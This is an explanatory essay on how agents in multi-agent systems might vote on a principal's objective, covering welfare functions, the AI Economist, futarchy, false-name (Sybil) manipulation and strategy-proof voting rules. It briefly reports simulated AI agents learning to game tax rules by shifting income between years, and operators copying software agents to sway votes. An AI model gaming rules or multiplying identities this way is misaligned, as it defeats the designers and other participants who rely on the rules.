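# Voting on a principal's objective in multi-agent systems: one fixed vote or repeated votes

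## What it means for agents to set a principal's objective

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers, such as people, firms or computer programs, act in the same environment, and how well each one does depends on what the others do. In some of these systems, one party sets the rules under which everyone else acts. This could be a government that sets tax rates, the operator of an online marketplace who sets fees, or a program that plays the government in an economic simulation. Economists call the rule-setter the principal and the others the agents. The principal chooses rules to maximize some quantity, called its objective, such as total income or the income of whoever earns least.

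The designer of a multi-agent system usually chooses the principal's objective. Alternatively, the agents can vote on the objective, and the principal then works out which taxes or fees best achieve it. The scheme is static if the agents vote once and the principal keeps the result, and dynamic if they vote again later and the new result replaces or adjusts the old one.

### Two uses of the word "principal"

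In mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for self-interested players, the principal is the one who sets the rules. Readers who know the word from writing on AI will probably expect the opposite meaning. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes the principal as the player who sets the rules of exchange for the others, also called the "social planner". Voting schemes use the word in the same way.

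Writing on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, mostly uses "principal" for the people an AI system serves. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, takes the word from the economics of delegation, where an employer (the principal) hands a task to an employee (the agent) who may have other aims and know things the employer does not. When the term is applied to AI, the human is the principal and the system is the agent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, uses the term for those whose instructions Claude should heed and for whom it should act, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and the users.

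The labels "principal" and "agent" can be reversed. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies one robot that assists several humans with different preferences and tries to maximise a combination of their rewards. It calls the humans principals and the robot the agent. In a voting scheme, the robot's nearest counterpart is the principal, since it takes the combined preferences as its objective, and the humans' counterparts are the agents. The confusion is understandable because a principal that optimises whatever the agents voted for is also, in LaCroix's sense, working on their behalf.

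### One round, with numbers

A principal could adopt either of two policies for three agents. Policy A leaves the agents with incomes of 12, 6 and 3, while policy B leaves them with 8, 5.5 and 5. Policy B spreads income more evenly but produces less of it, as can happen when people respond to higher taxes by working less.

Which policy is better depends on how one turns three incomes into a single number. A formula that does this is a welfare function. Strictly, it combines utilities, which measure how well off each agent is by its own lights, and the example lets income stand in for utility. Three welfare functions come up constantly:

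| Welfare function | What it computes | Policy A (12, 6, 3) | Policy B (8, 5.5, 5) | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the sum | 21 | 18.5 | A |
| Egalitarian | the minimum | 3 | 5 | B |
| Nash | the product | 216 | 220 | B |

The sum does not depend on how income is divided among the agents. The minimum depends only on the worst-off agent's income, so B would still win if the first agent's 8 fell to 5. The product depends on proportional changes. Moving from B to A multiplies the first agent's income by 1.5, the second's by about 1.09, and the third's by 0.6. The product of these is about 0.98, just under 1, so B wins narrowly.

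The units of utility can also change the result. Suppose the third agent states its utility on a scale ten times finer, so that its 3 and 5 become 30 and 50. The sum is now 48 under A and 63.5 under B, so B wins. The minimum is 6 under A and 5.5 under B, so A wins. Both results are reversed, although no agent's situation has changed. The product is 2,160 under A and 2,200 under B, so it still favours B, because rescaling one agent's utility multiplies both products by the same factor. Anyone who uses the sum or the minimum must first establish that a unit means the same thing for every agent.

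*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that with a single agent, these criteria all reduce to maximising that agent's utility. The objective is equally unambiguous in a game where all agents receive the same payoff. A vote on the objective matters only where the agents' interests diverge, as they do between A and B.

A round is the period from one vote to the next. With the three agents it could run like this:

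1. The agents cast ballots on the objective. Say the choice is between the sum and the minimum, and each agent votes for the one that will leave it with more income. Agents 1 and 2 do better under A (12 against 8, and 6 against 5.5), so they vote for the sum. Agent 3 does better under B and votes for the minimum.
2. A voting rule, which voting theory calls a social choice function, turns the ballots into one objective. By simple majority the sum wins, two to one.
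3. The principal looks for the rules that make the sum as large as possible and announces them. That is policy A.
4. The agents act under those rules. They work, trade and pay their taxes, and end up with 12, 6 and 3.
5. The round closes. Whatever the agents have built up or used up carries over into the next one, and in a dynamic scheme they now vote again.

The first step is demanding because the agents must predict how the principal will act under each objective. To vote in its own interest, agent 2 has to foresee that the principal will choose A under the sum and B under the minimum. If agent 2 predicts wrongly, it may vote for an objective that leaves it worse off.

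### Where the idea came from

The methods for building an artificial principal come largely from work on taxation. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott et al., 2021) simulates an economy in which AI agents gather materials, trade them and build houses, while an AI planner sets income tax rates and returns the revenue in equal shares. The agents and the planner both learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Each agent's reward is its own utility, which rises with after-tax income and falls with labour, while the planner's reward is social welfare. Each simulation covers ten tax years of 100 steps each, and the planner can change the rates at the start of every year.

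Training the tax planner and the agents at the same time is unstable, because a change in either one's behaviour changes what is best for the other. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the agents to highly random taxes first and let the planner start optimising only once the agents could cope with a wide range of rates. In a one-step economy, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which is known to be optimal there. In one of the more complex worlds, with four agents, it beat that formula by 8 per cent on utilitarian welfare and 12 per cent on a measure that combines equality and productivity.

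The researchers gave the planner those two goals. The first is an average of the agents' utilities in which agents with low pre-tax income count for more. The second multiplies equality by total output. A simple version of the second goal defines equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal. For the three agents, the Gini coefficient is about 0.29 under A and 0.11 under B, so equality times total income is 15 for A and 16.5 for B. A planner with this goal would choose B, while one maximizing the plain sum would choose A.

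Zheng and colleagues list the designer's freedom to choose any objective among the advantages of their framework. The agents in the simulation respond to taxes, and even learn to game them by shifting income between years, but they have no say in what the taxes are meant to achieve. Researchers in the field understand that the choice of objective matters. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), how the learned tax schedules rank on welfare depends on which welfare function one picks.

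The economist Robin Hanson had separated the choice of goals from the choice of means two decades earlier, with human voters in mind. In *Futarchy*, he proposes a form of government in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare that officials can compute after the fact. The measure could start as gross domestic product, with additions for health, leisure or inequality. Betting markets then determine policy. Traders bet on what national welfare will be if a proposal passes and what it will be if it fails, and the organisers cancel the bets whose condition is not met. If the bets clearly indicate higher expected welfare with the proposal than without it, the proposal becomes law.

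Hanson argues that democracies are reasonably good at expressing what people want but bad at listening to those who know how to get it, whereas speculators who are wrong lose money and eventually stop trading. His proposal, futarchy, does not prescribe a goal, and he writes that the outcome could be anything from extreme socialism to an extremely small state, depending on what voters ask for. The journal version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), covers thirty-three design issues, but the argument rests on how well speculative markets have done elsewhere, and Hanson describes futarchy as untried in his own manifesto.

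A vote is unlikely to separate values from beliefs as cleanly as the slogan suggests. Agents 1 and 2 voted for the sum because they expected it to lead to policy A, which gives them a higher payoff. Their votes reflect both a preference and a forecast about policy, and nobody can tell the two apart from the ballots alone. This is no reason to give up on voting over objectives, but it does mean that the winning objective need not be a principle that anyone holds.

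### The formal version

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Social Environment Design*, joined the artificial planner to the vote. Their paper sets out a research agenda, with an apple-picking game as its illustration, and reports no experimental results, so it offers no evidence that such a scheme works well. Its use to a designer is that it states precisely what happens in a round. With some notation left out, the core is two lines:

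w = f(θ₁, θ₂, …)

choose φ to maximise w(φ, π), subject to D(φ₀, φ) ≤ δ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θᵢ | the type of participant i: a description of its preferences, as the participant reports it |
| f | the voting rule, which takes all the reported types and returns one welfare function |
| w | that welfare function, which is the principal's objective for the round |
| φ | the rules the principal sets, for example a tax schedule |
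| π | the strategies of all the agents taken together, where a strategy says what an agent does in each situation it may observe |
| φ₀ | an initial set of rules, from which the principal starts |
| D | a measure of the distance between two sets of rules |
| δ | the greatest distance from φ₀ that the principal may go |

The output of f is a function. In the three-agent example, f is majority rule and it returns "add up the incomes". Only the second line applies that formula to actual policies. The paper lists the same three welfare functions as the table of incomes above, except that it takes the n-th root of the product, where n is the number of agents. This gives 6 for A and about 6.04 for B, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

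Most of the difficulty comes from π. The agents see the rules before they act, so their behaviour depends on φ, and the principal has to judge each possible φ by the behaviour it will produce. This makes the second line a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and the followers respond. *Large Legislative Models* (2024), a follow-up that builds on this part of the model, gives the equilibrium condition: φ must give the principal its highest expected payoff when the followers' joint strategy is a best response in the game that φ creates. A principal that ignored this would see the agents produce 21 units under policy A and wrongly conclude that it could give everyone 7, because the agents produce less than 21 under flatter rules.

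The first type in the list, θ₁, belongs to the principal, so its own preferences may enter the vote. The formula leaves open how much they count. At one extreme f ignores them, and at the other f returns whatever the principal wants, regardless of how the agents vote. Even if the principal has only one ordinary vote, that vote can be decisive. If it prefers the minimum, the earlier count of two to one for the sum becomes a two-two tie, and the objective then depends on the tie-break. An assessment of such a scheme should therefore first check how f treats the principal's ballot.

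The only link between rounds is that each starts from the state in which the last one ended, so savings, debts and depleted resources carry over. The principal maximises only the current round's objective. If the agents fish in a shared lake and have voted for the largest total catch, the rules that produce the biggest catch this round may leave few fish for the next. The objective w(φ, π) would account for that loss only if the agents had voted for a welfare function that values the fish left in the water.

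The constraint D(φ₀, φ) ≤ δ limits how far the principal can move from its starting point φ₀, and the designer chooses the limit δ. The paper describes φ₀ only as some initial action. If a designer takes it to be the rules of the previous round, the constraint limits how much the rules can change in each round, but small changes can add up over many rounds. If φ₀ stays the same throughout, the rules always remain within δ of it. In both readings the constraint applies to the rules and not to the objective, so a single vote can still change the objective from the sum to the minimum, even if the principal may then act on the new objective only in part.

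### One vote or many

The two schemes differ only slightly in notation. In a static scheme, the agents report their types once, f returns w₁, and the principal uses w₁ in every later round. In a dynamic scheme, the agents report again in round 2, f returns w₂, and so on. Later votes may follow a schedule, or an event may trigger them, such as the lowest income falling below an agreed floor.

In a static scheme, only the objective is fixed. The principal can still revise its rules at any time, and the agents can change their behaviour. For example, a planner runs a static scheme if it resets tax rates every year but always aims to maximise the sum the agents once voted for.

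A small change to the example shows how the two schemes differ. In round 1 the agents choose the sum, and the principal adopts A. Before round 2 a change in agent 2's trade lowers its income under A from 6 to 5. Incomes under B are unchanged. In the static scheme the principal compares totals of 20 and 18.5 and stays with A. In the dynamic scheme agent 2 would now be better off under B (5.5 against 5), so it votes with agent 3 for the minimum, and the principal switches to B. Agent 1 loses 4 units of income because agent 2's income under A fell by 1. Whether this means the dynamic scheme is working as intended or is a reason to distrust it depends on what the agents were entitled to expect after the first vote.

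A new vote can also adjust the old objective without replacing it. The agents can vote on a weight between 0 and 1, and the principal then maximises a mixture that gives this weight to the minimum income and the rest to the sum of incomes. With the original incomes, A is the better policy as long as the weight on the minimum is below five ninths (about 0.56). A second vote that moves the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 therefore leaves everyone's income unchanged, while one that moves it from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the principal switch to policy B. Since the size of a change in the objective is a poor guide to the size of its effects, a designer who wants to limit disruption has to watch both the objective and the effects.

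Some systems with repeated voting are not dynamic schemes in this sense. In Democratic AI, a system that learns to share out money among human players, people vote on the redistribution policies themselves. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy using language models. At the end of each tax year, its workers can vote to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger, but every planner has to maximise the same welfare function. The workers can therefore dismiss a planner that serves the objective badly, but they cannot vote to change the objective.

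## Deciding who votes and on what

Before the first vote, the designer has to settle what the ballot asks and who gets one. Either choice can change which objective wins.

### Four kinds of ballot

The agents can vote on a named welfare function, such as the sum or the minimum, or on a weight between two such functions. They can also vote on a concrete policy, or on the planner who will choose the policy. These options differ in what voters need to know and how much freedom the principal keeps.

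| On the ballot | What voters must know | What the principal still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A named welfare function | Which policy the principal will adopt under each function, and how they will fare under it | All the rules, as long as they serve the chosen function |
| A weight between two functions | The same for every possible weight, and the units of both functions | All the rules, as long as they serve the mixture |
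| A concrete policy | How they will fare once everyone has adapted to the policy | Only how to carry it out |
| The planner | How capable each candidate is, and what it will aim for | Everything, until the voters can replace it |

A vote on a weight is less precise than it looks, because many different weights lead to the same policy. The wording of the ballot can matter more than the number. In the three-agent example, policy A brings incomes of 12, 6 and 3, and policy B brings 8, 5.5 and 5. If the principal maximizes a weighted mixture of total and minimum income, it picks A when the weight on the total is above about 0.44. If the mixture uses average income instead, the threshold is about 0.71, so a weight of 0.6 leads to B rather than A.

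When agents vote on policies, they don't have to predict the principal, though they still have to predict one another. However, a policy does not adapt. If B stops being the best policy for the worst-off agent, a principal whose objective is the minimum will look for a better one, but a principal ordered to carry out B has to stay with it.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their framework with Democratic AI, where people vote by majority on redistribution policies. In their framework, participants vote on objectives and the designer can choose any voting rule. They think this choice of rule could help prevent a tyranny of the majority. That is a weak argument for voting on objectives, since a designer can also choose the voting rule when people vote on policies.

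There is a better argument for their conclusion. Suppose a policy C would leave the three agents with 13, 7 and 0. Agents 1 and 2 both prefer C to A and to B, so C wins a majority vote on policies. If the agents can only choose among the sum, the minimum and the product, they cannot get C, because its total of 20 is less than A's 21 and its minimum and product are both 0. Under the sum, a majority can still gain at agent 3's expense, but only if total income does not fall.

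This protection depends on who draws up the list. Zhang and colleagues also allow custom welfare functions, and agents 1 and 2 could nominate "the incomes of agents 1 and 2 added together". That function gives 20 for C, 18 for A and 13.5 for B, so the majority would still get C.

Voters who choose a planner can judge the candidates by their records, which may be easier than working out the effects of a formula. However, their votes influence the objective only if the candidates have different aims, and the planners in the LLM Economist all have the same aim.

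### Why an agent prefers one objective to another

The three agents vote for whichever objective they expect to benefit them more, but their stakes differ. Agent 1 gains 4 from the utilitarian objective and agent 2 gains only 0.5, while agent 3 gains 2 from the egalitarian one. If the ballot also lists the product, there are still only two possible outcomes, because the principal would choose B under both the product and the minimum. All three agents are therefore indifferent between those two objectives.

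A preference of this kind can change when the principal becomes better at finding policies. Suppose the principal discovers a policy D with incomes of 8, 6.5 and 6. Maximizing the sum still selects A, because D's total is only 20.5, but maximizing the minimum now selects D. Agent 2 would get 6.5 under the minimum and 6 under the sum, so it switches its vote without changing its views on fairness or anything else, and the egalitarian objective wins two to one.

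People seem to choose partly in this way. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies built around a tree-harvesting game. Each participant played in a group with three computer-controlled players and an AI assistant, and chose whether the assistant's principle would be to help the players who started out worst off or to harvest as many trees as possible by helping those in the best positions. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

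In four of the five studies, participants who did not know their position were significantly more likely to choose the principle that favours the worst-off, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times those of participants who did. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant difference. That study was small, but it is a reason to word the objectives on a ballot carefully.

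The researchers also moved participants to new positions after the game and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off would now lose out if they kept to that choice. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen without knowing their position kept to it, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known. These participants were choosing alone, so the result applies only loosely to voting. Still, it suggests that self-interest explains much, but not all, of how people choose between objectives, and that simulated agents who vote purely on income would be more selfish than the people they represent.

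### The apple-picking game

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their framework with a game in which seven agents pick apples in a shared orchard that starts with 64 apples. A picked apple can grow back, but the chance depends on how many apples remain nearby. It is 2.5 per cent per time step with four neighbours and zero with none, so if agents pick every apple in an area, none will grow back there.

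The principal sets three tax rates, one for an agent's first 10 apples, one for the next 10 and one for everything above 20. It collects the tax every 50 steps, which makes 20 tax periods in an episode of 1,000 steps, and shares the revenue equally. Several tax periods pass between one vote and the next. The principal's objective is

η × total + (1 − η) × minimum

where the total is the number of apples all agents collect, the minimum is the number collected by the agent with the fewest, and η is a weight between 0 and 1. With η at 1 the objective is utilitarian, and with η at 0 it is egalitarian.

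Each agent has a selfishness σ between 0 and 1, which the game draws at random and then keeps fixed. An agent with σ = 1 gets its reward only from its own apples after tax, while an agent with σ = 0 gets it only from the apples of the group around it. The voting rule sets η to the average selfishness of the seven agents.

This is a convenient way to get a number, but an agent's selfishness doesn't reliably show which objective it would prefer. A completely selfish agent that is bad at picking apples may well do better if the principal looks after whoever has least, yet the rule counts it as full support for the total. The rule can also be wrong about a completely unselfish agent. If an agent with σ = 0 can see the whole orchard, its reward is the sum of everyone's apples after tax. Taxes paid and shares received cancel out, so this sum equals the total harvest. Such an agent should prefer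 η = 1, but the rule counts it as a vote for η = 0.

Averaging also keeps the objective near the middle. With seven random draws, η falls between about 0.39 and 0.61 roughly two times in three, and outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8 less than once in 200 times. At η = 0.5, a fairly utilitarian compromise that no agent voted for, the principal will give up at most one apple of total harvest to get one more apple for the worst-off agent.

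Another problem with the formula as printed is that both terms count the apples an agent collects, not what it has after tax and redistribution. Giving apples to the poorest agent therefore doesn't raise the minimum, and the tax can raise it only by changing who picks. A designer who wants redistribution to count should use after-tax apples.

The obvious fix is to ask each agent which η it wants, given what it expects the principal to do. The designer then needs a voting rule that works even when agents exaggerate their preferences. Zhang and colleagues have released the code for the game, but without experimental results it is unknown how the principal would behave under different values of η, or whether voting would make the agents better off.

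### Who gets a vote, and how much it counts

The simplest rule gives each agent one vote, but it treats agent 2's stake of 0.5 the same as agent 1's stake of 4. A designer could instead weight votes by what each agent stands to gain or lose, and in the example, the sum would then win by 4.5 to 2. But the designer has to learn the stakes from the agents, and each has a reason to overstate its own. Weights based on wealth are easier to verify, but they give more say to agents that earlier policies made rich.

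Weights are harder to avoid when agents represent people. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each act for one household, and agent 3 is a program that acts for ten households with the same income. If votes count by household, the minimum wins by ten to two. But the welfare function should then count households too. Total income across the twelve households is 48 under A and 63.5 under B, so the sum also leads to B and no vote is needed. Counting households in the vote but agents in the welfare function creates an avoidable conflict.

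Some of the people affected may have no agent. Zhang and colleagues warn that how well their framework works depends on including everyone with a stake. In the example, a household that buys from agent 1 but has no agent of its own is left out of both the vote and the sum.

Zhang and colleagues let the principal's own preferences count in the vote so that their framework can represent moral commitments that do not depend on the voters, as well as auctions, where the seller may care only about revenue. A principal with moral commitments would do better to state them openly as limits on the ballot. The agents would then know which objectives are ruled out, and the principal would not need a vote of its own.

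Newcomers raise a similar question. If a fourth agent with the same interests as agent 3 joins after the first round, a static scheme binds it to an objective it never voted on. In a dynamic scheme, it can vote in the next round and turn a two-to-one majority into a tie. A waiting period before newcomers may vote gives the existing agents time to adapt, but leaves the newcomers temporarily unable to vote.

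### Copied agents

One vote per agent works only if someone can count the agents. This is difficult with software because an operator can easily start another copy of a program. If agent 3's operator runs three copies, the minimum beats the sum three to two instead of losing two to one. The operator gets the policy it wanted, although nobody's preferences have changed.

Identities on open networks for AI agents can be very easy to create. Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, claimed 1.5 million agent accounts in early 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 humans behind those accounts, or about 88 accounts per person. Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes.

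Copies can affect more than the vote. If the principal shares tax revenue of 6 equally among three agents, agent 3 receives 2. If agent 3's operator adds two copies, there are five shares and the operator collects three of them, or 3.6. An idle copy can also make the egalitarian objective useless for choosing between policies A and B. If the copy earns nothing under either policy and gets no share of any revenue, the minimum is 0 under both. The product is also 0 under both, so the principal can't use it to choose either.

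This matters in open systems, where agents come from outside and the designer sees only their accounts, but not in a closed simulation where the designer creates every agent.

### What a voting rule can do when identities are free

Voting theorists call this false-name manipulation, and computer security researchers call it a Sybil attack. A rule is false-name-proof if no agent can gain by voting under more than one identity. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) shows that majority rule is not false-name-proof, with the same numbers as above, one voter against two.

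Conitzer and Yokoo then describe a false-name-proof rule for two options. If all votes agree, the agreed option wins; otherwise a coin flip decides. Extra votes are useless under this rule because one vote is enough to break the other side's unanimity, and more votes have no further effect. A serious drawback is that the rule ignores the size of a majority. If 100 agents favour the sum and one favours the minimum, each objective wins half the time. They report that, in a certain sense, no false-name-proof rule does better.

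The position is worse with more than two options. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) studies rules that are false-name-proof, never give an agent a reason to abstain, and are neutral, meaning that they treat all options alike. It proves that every such rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, the rule draws two options at random and picks the one that all voters prefer, or flips a coin if they disagree. So if every agent ranks the sum first among three objectives, the sum still wins at most two times in three, because one of the three possible pairs does not include it. With ten objectives, a unanimous favourite wins at most one time in five.

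Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) prove in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* that guarding only against exact copies, the easiest manipulation for an operator, is not enough for rules that involve no chance. Suppose an operator adds a copy of a ballot already in the count. The result cannot get better for the voter who cast the original, or copying would be worthwhile. It cannot get worse either, or the added voter would have done better by not voting. If no voter is indifferent between options, the result must therefore stay the same.

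The number of identical ballots therefore cannot matter. A two-to-one vote for the sum must produce the same result as a one-to-one tie. But in a tie, only their names distinguish the two objectives, so a rule that doesn't use chance has to favour one of them in advance.

Giving one option a head start can stop duplicate ballots from changing the result, and it works reasonably well for some ballots. Suppose agents vote on a weight, and each has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. The designer sets a default, and the weight moves only if every agent wants to move it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest change any agent wants. With a default of 0.5 and favourites of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, the result is 0.6, however many copies of each ballot arrive. If one agent wants 0.3, the weight stays at 0.5.

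Something similar is possible when the ballot consists of separate yes-or-no items, such as whether the objective should include leisure and whether it should include an income floor. Bonifacio and Fioravanti point out that if each agent's view of one item does not depend on the other items, the designer can adopt every item that at least one agent wants, or only those that all agents want. Copying an agent does not change the result under either rule. However, both rules give each agent a great deal of power, since any one agent can add an item under the first rule or block one under the second.

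### Making copies expensive, or checking who is behind them

The impossibility results assume that identities cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume instead that each agent's first vote is free and every further vote costs an amount c, measured as a share of what the agent gains if its side wins. Under the best false-name-proof rule for two options, the leading side then wins with probability one half plus c times its lead in votes, capped at 1. If one side gets no votes, the other wins outright.

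With c = 0.15, the minimum wins with probability 0.35 when it has one vote against two. Two extra copies would give it three votes against two and raise the probability to 0.65. That increase of 0.30 equals the cost of the two copies, so agent 3's operator has nothing to gain by adding them. In income terms, agent 3 gains 2 from winning, so each copy must cost at least 0.3. Agent 1 gains 4, so each of its copies must cost at least 0.6. The designer therefore has to base the price on the agent with the most at stake.

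The lottery becomes less of a problem as the electorate grows. Wagman and Conitzer prove that if agents' preferences are independent, the probability that the majority's choice wins approaches 1, because close results become rare. Once c reaches one half, the rule is the same as majority rule.

This result depends on each manipulator paying for its own copies. When agents on the same side can share the cost, the best available rule is much weaker. With c = 0.1 and between one third and two thirds of agents on each side, that rule picks the minority's option at least 40 per cent of the time in very large electorates. Software agents could easily share costs, since one company may run many legitimate agents with the same interests. Fees may also stop the poorest agents from voting if the designer cannot tell a first identity from a second and has to charge for both.

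Checking identities works better where it is possible, and the organiser need not check everyone. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) describes checking only some of the ballots, after seeing the result. For a majority vote, Conitzer and Yokoo explain that if the losing side has n votes, the organiser asks n + 1 of the winning side's voters for proof of identity, removes those who do not answer, and counts again.

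In the case of the copied agent, the minimum leads three to two, so the organiser asks all three of its voters to prove who they are. The operator can do this for only one of them, and the other two drop out. The sum now leads two to one, and it wins after both of its voters prove who they are. In a vote of 600 to 400, the organiser would have to check 401 of the 1,000 voters.

Social connections can take the place of documents. An operator can freely link its own accounts to each other, but getting strangers to link to them is harder. The organiser can therefore exclude accounts whose only connection to trusted accounts runs through a single other account. This will also exclude some honest newcomers with few connections. A CAPTCHA, a test that people pass easily and computers do not, doesn't help when the legitimate voters are programs.

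When software agents vote, the designer should check the identity of the person or company running each agent. The designer can register these operators and give each operator one vote, or a weight based on how many people it represents, regardless of how many copies it runs. Operators then can't gain votes by running more copies, but separate operators can still agree to vote together, and one operator can still pay others to register on its behalf.

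## Choosing the voting rule

The choice of voting rule depends on whether agents report a number, a ranking of objectives, or the amount they each stand to gain. The rule also affects whether an agent can get a better result by misreporting what it wants.

### A single weight

Suppose five agents vote on the weight that the principal gives to the minimum income, with the rest going to total income. Their favourite weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the mean is 0.5. If the agent that wants 0.9 reports 1 instead, the mean rises to 0.52, which that agent prefers.

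The other agents can exaggerate too. Each will report 1 if the result is too low for it and 0 if the result is too high. The result settles at 0.4, with the agents that want 0.7 and 0.9 reporting 1 and the other three reporting 0. The agent that wants 0.4 gets it, but only by reporting 0. The principal still has a usable weight but can no longer tell from the ballots what the agents want.

If everyone is honest, the median, or middle report in sorted order, is 0.4. The agent that wants 0.9 can't raise it by reporting 1, because its report is already above the middle. It could move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which would lower it. Likewise, by misreporting, the agents that want 0.2 and 0.3 could only raise the median, and the agent that wants 0.4 already has its favourite. Both rules end at 0.4 here by coincidence. If the middle agent wanted 0.65, the median would be 0.65,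 but the mean of the exaggerated reports would be 0.6.

This argument assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each agent has one favourite weight and, of two weights on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, credit the idea to Duncan Black, who in 1948 studied votes on options along a line. With an odd number of such voters, the median favourite also beats every other option in a majority vote. In the example, three of the five agents prefer 0.4 to any higher weight, and three prefer it to any lower one.

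Rules other than the median also have this protection. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) studied rules under which each agent reports only its favourite point. His theorem, which *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) restates, covers those that treat all agents alike and never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Such a rule is strategy-proof on single-peaked preferences if and only if it adds ballots fixed by the designer, one fewer than there are agents, to the real ones and takes the median of them all.

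With five agents, there are four fixed ballots. If two are set at 0 and two at 1, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median. If three are set at 0 and one at 1, the result is 0.3, because the weight can rise only as far as four of the five agents want. Setting all four at 0.5 gives the rule that has a default of 0.5 and resists copied agents.

The agents don't need to count equally, either. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) describes a broader family of strategy-proof rules in which the result depends on which agent wants what. If the agent that wants 0.9 represents three households and the others represent one each, the designer can take the median over households, which is 0.7.

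Agents may still fail to see that honesty is their best strategy. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) points out that, with three or more voters, the median fails a stricter test, which requires the worst possible result of honesty to be at least as good as the best possible result of lying. If an agent wants 0.4 and reports it, the result can still be 1 if all the others report 1, while a false report of 0.5 can lead to 0.4 if all the others report 0.4. To see that honesty is best, the agent therefore has to compare the two reports against the same set of other ballots. The rules that pass the stricter test combine taking the lowest report, taking the highest and letting one agent decide. Most designers would do better to keep the median and explain to agents why honesty is their best strategy.

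### When the median fails

It is tempting to assume that preferences over a weight are single-peaked because a weight is a number. But agents care about the policy that the weight produces. Suppose the principal can choose a policy M as well as the familiar policies A and B:

| Policy | Weight on the minimum that leads to it | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 1/3 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
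| M | between 1/3 and 2/3 | 12.5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | above 2/3 | 8 | 5.5 | 5 |

Agent 2 likes low weights best and middle weights least, so its preferences are not single-peaked. If the agents honestly report 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the median is 0.5, the principal adopts M, and agent 2 gets 4. If agent 2 reports 0.9 instead, the median is 0.8, the principal adopts B, and agent 2 gets 5.5. Before relying on the median, a designer who can simulate the system should therefore check how each agent's income changes as the weight rises.

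The table also shows that agents often favor a range of weights rather than a single one. Agent 3, for example, is equally happy with any weight above 2/3. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) reports broad agreement that medians are the best rules for single-peaked preferences, but notes that theorists know rather little about slightly different settings.

Voting on several weights raises a further problem. A designer might let agents vote separately on a weight for leisure and a weight for the minimum income, and take the median of each. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends its account of strategy-proof rules to this case, provided that preferences are separable, meaning that what an agent wants for one weight does not depend on the others.

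Without separability, agents can gain by lying. Suppose one agent wants the weights on leisure and the minimum income to both be 0.2, but cares most about keeping them equal. The other two agents vote for 0 and 1 on leisure, and both vote for 1 on the minimum income, so that weight will be 1 whatever the first agent does. If the first agent honestly reports 0.2 for leisure, the weights are 0.2 and 1, but if it reports 1, both weights are 1, which it prefers.

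The medians of the separate coordinates may not make sense together. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) gives the example of three voters who want (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has a median of 0, so the result is (0, 0, 0). If the coordinates are the weights on the sum, the product and the minimum, the principal has nothing to maximise. The paper also notes that groups of voters can manipulate separate medians by lying together, even though single voters with suitable preferences cannot.

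Black's result about majority votes doesn't extend to several dimensions either. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, find conditions under which no option can beat the mean voter's favourite if a change requires a 64 per cent majority. A simpler solution is to have the agents choose among options on a line, such as a list of ready-made mixtures ordered from most utilitarian to most egalitarian. The designer then decides which mixtures are available, and still has to check that the agents' preferences along the list are single-peaked.

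### Majority cycles

Named objectives have no natural order, so agents have to rank them. Suppose the principal would adopt a different policy under each of three welfare functions, utilitarian (U), Nash (N) and egalitarian (E):

| Objective | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 14 | 3 | 4 | 21 | 168 | 3 |
| N | 9 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 189 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

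Agent 1 ranks the objectives U-N-E, agent 2 ranks them N-E-U and agent 3 ranks them E-U-N. Agents 1 and 3 prefer U to N, agents 1 and 2 prefer N to E, and agents 2 and 3 prefer E to U. Each objective therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. Policies A, M and B also form a cycle, since A beats B, B beats M, and M beats A.

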